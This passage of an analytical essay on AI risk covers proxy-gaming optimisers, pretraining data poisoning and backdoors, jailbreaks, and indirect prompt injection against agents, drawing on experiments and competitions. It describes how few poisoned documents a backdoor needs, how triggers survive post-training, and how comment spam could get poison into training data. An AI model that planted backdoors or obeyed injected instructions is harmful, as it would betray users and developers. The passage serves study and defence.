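The shared limit seems the most doubtful condition. It implies that the robot always gains room to raise the proxy by letting an omitted attribute decline, but an exploiter may need some of what the principal values. A recommender that made its users miserable enough would drive them away and lose the attention it was built to capture. Spammers need people to keep reading email. In such cases the exploiter has its own reason to stop, which is another form of the argument about preserving the metric.

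The distinction between hostile and self-interested behaviour also matters when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human intervene. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, much like an agent who picks exploit C. The human's best policy is then to switch it off immediately and get no benefit from it. An efficient robot, by contrast, lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy gains from it. The human can get steady improvements from an efficient robot by rewarding the attributes that currently matter most and updating the proxy often. But this works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to react and doesn't interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy. Both requirements become harder to meet as the robot becomes more capable.

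### When shared resources start to matter

The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't give a level of capability at which the harm begins. That level probably depends on how much of the resource is idle. Suppose a company owns 1,000 processors and needs 700 of them. An AI exploiter that secretly ran its own jobs on 300 would cost the company little more than electricity. At 400 it would displace 100 processors' worth of the company's work, and at 1,000 it would displace all of it. The damage stays close to zero for the first 300 processors, then grows with each additional one the exploiter takes until the company has none left.

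Some resources have no slack. The programmer who pads his line count takes his free afternoon out of paid working time, so his goal and his employer's conflict even at a very low level of capability. People's attention is similar, since an hour spent on one thing can't be spent on another. By contrast, an exploiter would need enormous capability before its use of a country's electricity or farmland noticeably affected anyone else.

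How much the exploiter wants also matters. Once the programmer has the whole day free, getting better at gaming the line count gains him nothing more. An agent that always prefers a higher score never reaches such a point, which is why the theorem has to assume that optimisation continues without end. Growing capability leads to unlimited conflict over resources only when the exploiter's wants are also unlimited.

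### Opponents who want the loss

Some opponents do want the principal to lose. A government at war wants its enemy's systems to misidentify targets, and a saboteur who alters road signs wants traffic to go wrong. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that even the saboteur prefers some alterations to others, since turning a stop sign into a yield sign serves him better than changing "no left turn" to "right turn only". Other opponents are hostile only up to a point. A state may fear retaliation or depend on the same banks as its rival.

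Suppose an agent values each unit of the principal's loss at w units of his own gain. With only A, B and C available, he picks A if w is below about 0.08 and C if it is above 0.1, so a mild grudge is enough to raise the harm from 2 to 100. Once D is available, he picks it at every w from 0 to 3.9, so a purely selfish agent and a moderately vindictive one make the same choice. A negative w represents goodwill. With D available, he stays with A only if he minds each unit of the principal's loss at least about a third as much as a unit of his own loss.

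## Why do large models need about as few poisoned documents as small ones?

A data poisoner has to change a model that learns from far more text than he could write. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Shorter stages, together called post-training, then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

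Developers can't check how a model behaves on every possible input, so they rely on tests. The test scores are the proxy M, and good behaviour towards users is the goal G. A model with a backdoor can score well on M and still behave badly towards users, because the planted behaviour appears only with its trigger, which the tests almost certainly don't contain.

### A percentage or a number?

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needs a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, gave the attacker 0.1%. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, large models would be harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common guideline, Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Under this guideline, a model with 600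 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to supply 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest pretraining poisoning experiment at the time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random points in training, and used three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

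The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

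With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with what an attacker would need under the older assumption.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
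| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The experiment shows that the number needed lies between 100 and 250 at every size, but not that it is exactly constant. This rules out growth in proportion to the data, because the smallest model needs more than 100 documents and sees about a twentieth as much text as the largest, which would then need more than 2,100. The number could still have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 over this range, or roughly as the 0.3 power of the amount of data. If that continued, a model trained on 100 times as much text as the largest one here would need at most about 1,000 documents.

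### How little clean data dilutes the poison

In the main experiment, larger models also trained on more data, so if they learn more readily, that could have hidden the effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the data separate these effects by keeping model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well in all of them.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, a public family of models whose intermediate versions are available. This one makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. A run at 0.1% has to process 50 times as much text as a run at 5% to see the same number, but it reached about the same attack success rate when it got there. They also poisoned versions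 of the model taken from early, halfway and almost the end of its original training. All three learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches, although the last had seen about four times as much clean text as the first. (A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Here it held 1,024 examples.)

The count also decided success in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model made by Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result. It learned the switch to German, with a success rate above 80%, from somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at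 all three dataset sizes they tried. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

For any success rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises β, the number of poisoned examples, by only about five. The formula is rough. For 80% success it gives 32 poisoned examples at the smaller size and 37 at the larger, fewer than were needed in the actual runs, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data would produce a different equation.

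The developer's training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the model's parameters. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5 runs, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times to carry out a hidden action. They also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the model never learned the action from fewer than 750, even when these made up 49% of the data. The number needed therefore varies a good deal with the behaviour and the training method, but for a given behaviour it stays roughly constant as the clean data grow.

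### Why dilution fails

The experiments directly test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, and whether the amount of clean data matters. They don't establish why clean data has so little effect.

Souly and colleagues found that when they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the models needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. A batch containing 50 poisoned examples produces one adjustment, while 50 batches with one example each produce 50. If this is right, it would help to explain the main result, because a few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens nearly all fall into different batches. So 250 documents give about 250 adjustments in a small model and in a large one. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

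Their other suggestion is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution. They cite a 2024 study by Bowen and others that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison, so only model size varied. The backdoor was meant to make an agent, a model that can operate a computer, run an attacker's command. The larger the model, the more often the attack succeeded after post-training. Hu and colleagues don't show that the larger models learned the backdoor from fewer examples. They guess that larger models retain rare associations better during later training.

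A third possibility is that ordinary text doesn't affect the backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, a billion more clean tokens contain nothing that contradicts the planted rule. One of Souly and colleagues' smaller tests is consistent with this. After GPT-3.5-turbo had learned to answer in German when the trigger appeared, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers weakened the backdoor considerably. Those examples didn't contain the trigger either, but they taught the model to avoid the planted behaviour. By contrast, a Llama model that had learned a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning needed about 100,000 unrelated examples to lose it. The models and backdoors differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

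### What is left after further training

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive any later training. In the Pythia experiments, continuing to pretrain on clean data for at least 1,700 steps slowly reduced the attack success rate. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, but Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain why.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much better. When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia model a simulated version of safety training, with German questions answered in English, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The gibberish models never went through post-training. Souly and colleagues therefore don't claim to have carried out a complete attack, and they describe the earlier evidence on survival as inconclusive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reported that gibberish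 backdoors lasted through post-training but that backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and others, found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

Hu and colleagues ran the missing test in October 2026 by putting their poisoned models through three stages of clean post-training. The table shows the attack success rate after all three stages for two kinds of trigger, a rare string and ordinary text that the agent encounters in its normal work.

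| Parameters | Rare trigger | Ordinary-text trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command, and they did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. But Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works, because a real agent would meet the trigger many times. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate by this measure would mean that each attempt works about 8% of the time.

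The poison in these runs was 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With the rare trigger and far less poison (50,000 or 2,500 documents), at most 1.4% of prompts succeeded, though each result comes from a single run. The small number of documents that produced gibberish in a model without post-training therefore seems too low for a more complicated behaviour that has to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and these results suggest that they do.

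Post-training sometimes disables backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned during fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Clean preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one, disabled that backdoor. The same kind of training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' agents, where the ordinary-text trigger worked 92.0% of the time before it and 91.3% after. Both teams used preference data about safe answers, which covers harmful requests directly but includes little about which commands to run on a computer. That may be why the results differ.

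None of these models is near the size of the most capable systems. Matsuoka (2026) makes the same point about Souly and colleagues' work in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, and adds that their main experiment covered only gibberish. A developer with a much larger model, longer post-training and its own filters might see a weaker or stronger effect.

### Poison without a trigger

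Not every poisoner needs a trigger. One who only wants to make a model worse could aim at its general quality, and here the share of the data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share ε of their training tokens was corrupted. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found approximately

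$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where a is not a whole number. An attacker who contributes N tokens to a dataset of T tokens has ε = N/T. For fixed C and a, the damage from a fixed number of documents therefore falls as the dataset grows.

How fast the damage from a fixed amount of poison falls as the dataset grows depends on the exponent a. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the share of poison, the damage should normally grow with the square of that share. To explain fractional exponents, they build a model in which much of the useful information sits in rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of these examples keeps out poison but also discards information, and the best compromise produces a fractional power. If the chance of an example larger than t falls as $t^{-q}$, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of features grows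 in step with the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful. For q = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33. A dataset 20 times as large would then divide the damage from the same poison by about 6 in the first case and 54 in the second.

This is a solvable model, not a description of a real language model. The fitted values of C and a both drift upwards with model size. A larger C makes a given share of poisoned data more harmful, while a larger a makes very small shares less harmful. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares than the backdoor studies, so the curve may not hold for shares as small as 250 documents in 260 billion tokens.

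A poisoner might instead want the model to favour one side of a dispute. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing small amounts of biased comparisons, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the biased comparisons did so a little over half the time.

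Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of tokens, but because larger models were trained on proportionally more text, their results can also be compared by number of poisoned tokens. The table pairs runs where that number is nearly the same. Shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
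|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

After pretraining, similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, even though the larger model had seen 11 times as much text. This agrees with Souly and colleagues. Some pairs match less well. For example, 520,000 poisoned tokens moved the largest model by 11.2 points, while 600,000 moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0.

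Instruction tuning, the post-training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reversed the advantage. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shifts in the large models are only a few points and were measured on 20 test items for each of three rivalries, so some may be noise.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models kept more of the poison's effect. Their models were mostly bigger, and their backdoor had a trigger. A preference without a trigger may be easier to overwrite, since any conversation in which the model gives balanced answers could weaken it. No experiment has varied the trigger and model size together, so this explanation is a guess. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that in fine-tuning, the strength of a covertly planted preference depended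 on the share of the data that was poisoned, with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

### A fixed effort against a growing target

An attacker still has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and others, is the main source on whether this is feasible. According to Souly and colleagues, it estimated that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is above even the older requirement of 0.1%. The cost can also be low. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report an estimate of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images.

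Wikipedia is an unusually well-known source, and it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. Graf and colleagues therefore simulated posting text in the comment sections of ordinary web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality text. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Placing 250 documents would then take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting. They used the filters of a single public dataset, and they caution that some sites may have protections against automated posting that their method missed.

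These estimates bear on whether damage grows with the exploiter's capability. If a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, he would need more capability to poison each larger model. But for a backdoor with a trigger, at least before post-training, the number of documents he needs hardly changes. Souly and colleagues' smallest model was trained on 48 million tokens for each of the 250 poisoned documents, and their largest on about a billion. The poisoner's power relative to the data rose more than twentyfold because the developer trained a bigger model, while he gained no skill and spent no more money. If the bigger model is also more popular, a poisoner who wants money breaks even sooner.

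Souly and colleagues go further and argue that attacks become easier with scale, because a larger dataset draws on more of the web and offers more places to insert material. That depends on how developers get the extra text. If they loosen their filters and the chance of inclusion doubles to 0.26%, the poisoner needs only about 96,000 attempts. If they add licensed books or text written by their own models, the chance of inclusion from the open web doesn't change, and the poisoner still needs about 190,000.

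## Do attackers of fixed skill do more damage as models grow more capable?

An attacker who poisons training data gains power as models grow, even if his skill stays the same, because the number of poisoned documents he needs stays roughly constant. But most outside attackers never reach the training data and can only influence a finished model through the text it reads. A more capable model may be harder for them to fool, but it can also do more harm when they succeed.

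Attackers do this in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that someone else's AI agent will read, as in the EchoLeak exploit against Microsoft Copilot. Both work because a model can judge a request only by how it reads.

### Attempts, success and harm

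The expected damage is a product of three factors:

$$\text{expected damage} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Suppose attackers fool an older model in 20% of attempts and each success does 10 units of damage, so the expected damage per attempt is 2 units. They fool a newer model in only 5% of attempts, but each success does 100 units of damage, so the expected damage per attempt is 5 units. Attackers succeed a quarter as often against the newer model but do 2.5 times as much expected damage. Their success rate would have to fall to 2% for the newer model to be no worse than the older one.

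The number of attempts can also change. An attacker who wants money and takes the same amount from each victim as before now earns a quarter as much per attempt. If three quarters of the attempts stop as a result, total damage falls from 2 to 1.25 per original attempt. If his takings per victim instead rise tenfold along with the harm, he earns more per attempt than before and will probably try more often.

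The damage per success must be averaged over only the attacks that succeed. Suppose half the attempts would each cause a minor harm of 10 and succeed 8% of the time, while the other half would each cause a grave harm of 190 and succeed 2% of the time. Multiplying the average success rate of 5% by the average attempted harm of 100 gives an expected damage of 5 per attempt. The true figure is 2.3, because most of the successes are minor. A success rate measured on mild requests is therefore a poor guide to the expected damage from grave ones.

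### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success of jailbreaks depends on the difference in capability between attacker and target. Both were language models, so the researchers could measure the capability of each by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets. The attackers were open models whose safety training the researchers had removed so that their refusals would not distort the results. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether the target had complied.

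An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Targets became slowly less vulnerable as their scores approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and much less vulnerable above it.

To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues use the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches a share between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. The capability gap δ is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. The success rate s follows

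$$\mathrm{logit}(s) = k\delta + b$$

which is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The median curve across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so an attacker facing a target with the same exam score succeeds 31% of the time. A curve fitted only to the Qwen2.5 family of models also came close to the results for closed models from Google and OpenAI.

They then used the median curve to forecast how a person of fixed skill would fare, assuming that such a person would score 0.898 on the exam. The formula gives these values:

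| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% |

As the score rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the success rate falls by a factor of 2.8, so the attacker's expected damage also falls unless a success against the better model does at least 2.8 times as much harm. From 0.95 to 0.99, the harm per success would have to grow about sixteenfold to offset the drop.

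Differences that large between nearly perfect scores are questionable. If a few per cent of the exam's official answers are wrong, a model that scores 0.99 may be no more capable than one that scores 0.95, yet the curve implies it is far safer. The forecast is also an extrapolation, because no attacker in the experiment scored above 0.62. At gaps below −3.5, where the median curve gives a success rate of about 0.1%, Panfilov and colleagues report only that rates did not exceed 20%.

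Four early Llama models from Meta did not fit the curve because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the cause was heavy safety training, which made the Llama 2 models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models fit the curve. A developer can apparently make a model much more robust than its capability would suggest, so the curve partly reflects how much safety training developers do.

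Exam scores are also a rough measure of an attacker's skill. Scores in social science subjects predicted attack success better than scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because persuading a model takes some of the same understanding as persuading a person. A less capable model trained specifically to attack could do better than its exam score implies. Human attackers also differ from simulated ones because they remember and reuse what worked, and they can copy better methods that others publish without becoming more capable themselves. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger methods shift the curve in the attacker's favour. Attackers can also buy help from a capable model, in which case their skill is no longer fixed.

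### Tests on agents in 2026

Newer tests on agents show a weaker link between capability and robustness. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it in its final answer to the user. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

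The correlation between attackers' success rate and a model's score on a difficult science exam was −0.31, which is not statistically significant. With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.55 in size to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more than raw capability, which agrees with the early Llama results.

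Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. Against Claude Opus 4.5, though, about 12,000 attempts produced successes in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants could also see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an agent that reads 1,000 outside documents a day, one in a hundred of them hostile, would be successfully attacked about once every 20 days.

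*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fixed attacker because it used injections written in advance and the same attack scenarios for every model. It tested 19 models as agents that could run any command on a computer inside a sealed test environment. An AI judge read the record of each run, and automatic checks looked for concrete traces such as altered credentials. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The table shows five models from OpenAI.

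| Model | Success by AI judge | Success by automatic checks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |

GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo and easier to hijack. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it often treated the injected instructions as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. A weak agent may fail at both. GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5, though the automatic checks showed a much smaller improvement than the judge did.

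Across models, the correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro score was −0.28, close to the competition's figure. The chart of this relation omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study. A spending limit cut short many of the runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its attack success rate of 3.2%, the lowest of any model, is not evidence of robustness.

A more capable model sometimes complies with malicious requests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 includes a test with 61 undisguised malicious programming requests. Mythos 5 refused 90.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, so it complied about twice as often, a difference of about three requests. The card also reports that Mythos 5 resisted injections about as well as its predecessors and achieved the best result so far on one outside test.

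None of these agent tests found the steep fall that Panfilov and colleagues describe. One reason may be that their targets ranged from a model with a billion parameters to the best systems of early 2025, while the competition compared only strong models. Another may be that a jailbreaker has to overcome a model's refusal, while an injection can succeed by looking like part of the task, which a more capable agent is better at completing.

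### What a misused model can teach

When an attacker jailbreaks a model for dangerous knowledge, the damage depends on whether he can use the answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions, so the first group in effect had the access that a successful jailbreak would give.

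Four people with AI access (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI access succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they tended to get further through the steps of each task.

So few people finished that the trial could not reliably detect even a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI access makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

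For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6 novices in 100 succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.32 means about two more successes per 100, and the range runs from two fewer to nine more. So even a jailbreak that always worked would have added little to what such novices could do, although nine more successes would matter a great deal if each were a catastrophe.

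Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Newer models also make fewer of the errors that hindered participants, such as giving wrong DNA sequences. But the trial supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. No comparable published trial seems to have tested the models of 2026.

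The results look very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A jailbreak may therefore increase the harm an attacker can do much more when knowledge is the only obstacle than when he also needs hands-on skill.

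People with more skill seem to gain more. In the June 2026 document, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A year earlier, Anthropic had added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

The strongest evidence for the 2026 statement comes from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Judges estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. In a separate trial, five teams planned a biological attack on paper, and every plan contained critical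 gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of replacing the world-class experts needed for a novel weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It did not test the designs in a laboratory before release.

The expert panels are small for such a large question. Anthropic followed Mythos 5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which its September 2026 *System Card* describes as even more capable. An outside critique, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that the model's chemical and biological risk evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

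The public can use Mythos 5 only in a form called Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers send risky questions to a weaker model. A person of modest skill who gets past the weaker model's refusals gets only the help that model can give. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unrestricted capabilities, for example by stealing the model. So the attackers whom Mythos 5 would help most also have the best chance of getting unrestricted access to it.

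### What an agent may touch

An agent's permissions limit the damage that one successful hijacking can do. In one of the competition's scenarios, attackers tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. If the assistant could also pay invoices, the same kind of injection could steal money, even with no increase in the attacker's skill or the model's capability.

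Suppose an assistant obeys 1% of hostile emails and receives 1,000 a year. If it can only sort mail and each mistake costs $50, the expected loss is $500 a year. If it can pay up to $2,000 at a time and every successful attack takes the full amount, the expected loss is $20,000. Reducing the share of hostile emails it obeys to 0.2% would cut this to $4,000, still eight times the loss from the assistant that only sorts mail. Without a payment limit, the first successful attack could empty the account, and at least one of the 1,000 attempts is practically certain to succeed.

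Nguyen and colleagues tried five kinds of attack: leaking data, altering data, gaining higher privileges, disabling safeguards and tampering with software that others install. Even an agent that an attacker has completely fooled cannot send out a password without network access, or infect users through software it cannot publish.

The tools around a model also affect how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own set-up and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, keeping the model and task the same. Only 22.4% worked again. This drop overstates the protection the tools gave, because some of the attacks had probably succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second try even in the original set-up. In the competition, attacks often failed when the organisers ran them again on the model they had beaten.

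The damage also depends on how many people rely on the agent's work. If an agent maintains software that 10,000 firms install, one planted flaw reaches all of them. Users of different agents can also share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that worked, with minimal changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Suppose 100 firms each have a 5% chance of losing 1 unit. The expected total loss is 5 units whether or not the firms share a weakness. If their risks are independent, all 100 will practically never lose at once, but if one flaw exposes them all, there is a 5% chance that they do.

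People probably give wider permissions to agents that do better work, and this may be the main way capability raises the damage per successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were already experimenting with agents. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly permissions widen as models improve.

### The record of real misuse

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines how 13 models respond to real web pages where attackers have planted instructions. Small models followed the instructions 4.2% of the time, large ones 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models 0.6%. Page format mattered more than model size. Models followed the instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its original code. Some models warned about the injection and followed it anyway. Low rates did not always mean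 robustness, because some models failed before producing a usable answer.

This shows that people make such attempts and how often they work in a test, but not how many agents have obeyed such pages in ordinary use or what their owners lost. Published exploits such as EchoLeak likewise show what an attacker could have taken, not what anyone took. Panfilov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real harm from jailbroken models remained rather limited, but they relied on sources from 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use.

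The record also misses cases, and which ones it misses depends on whether the attack succeeded. The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent hid it from the user, and a real victim of a hidden attack may never report it. A developer can look for misuse on its own service, but not among people who run an open model on their own computers. Failed attempts mostly go unrecorded, so a count of known cases can't be turned into a success rate. If reported cases doubled while the number of users tripled, misuse per user would have fallen by a third, provided victims were as likely to notice it as before.

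A known case also doesn't show what the attacker would have managed without AI, which is why the laboratory trial included a group with only the internet. A short record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Two years without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate of up to 1.5 a year.

Researchers have measured success rates far better than the other two factors, with hundreds of thousands of recorded attempts, but the results differ on how much capability helps the defender. Evidence on the number of attempts comes mostly from contests that paid people to attack. Evidence on damage per success consists of one laboratory trial, small expert panels, and arguments about what agents are allowed to do. A novice of fixed skill seeking laboratory help probably gained little from mid-2025 models. Someone who hijacks agents probably does more damage than before where owners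 have widened their agents' permissions faster than attacks have become harder, but there are no figures for how often that has happened.

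## What happens when the exploiter is itself an AI that grows more capable?

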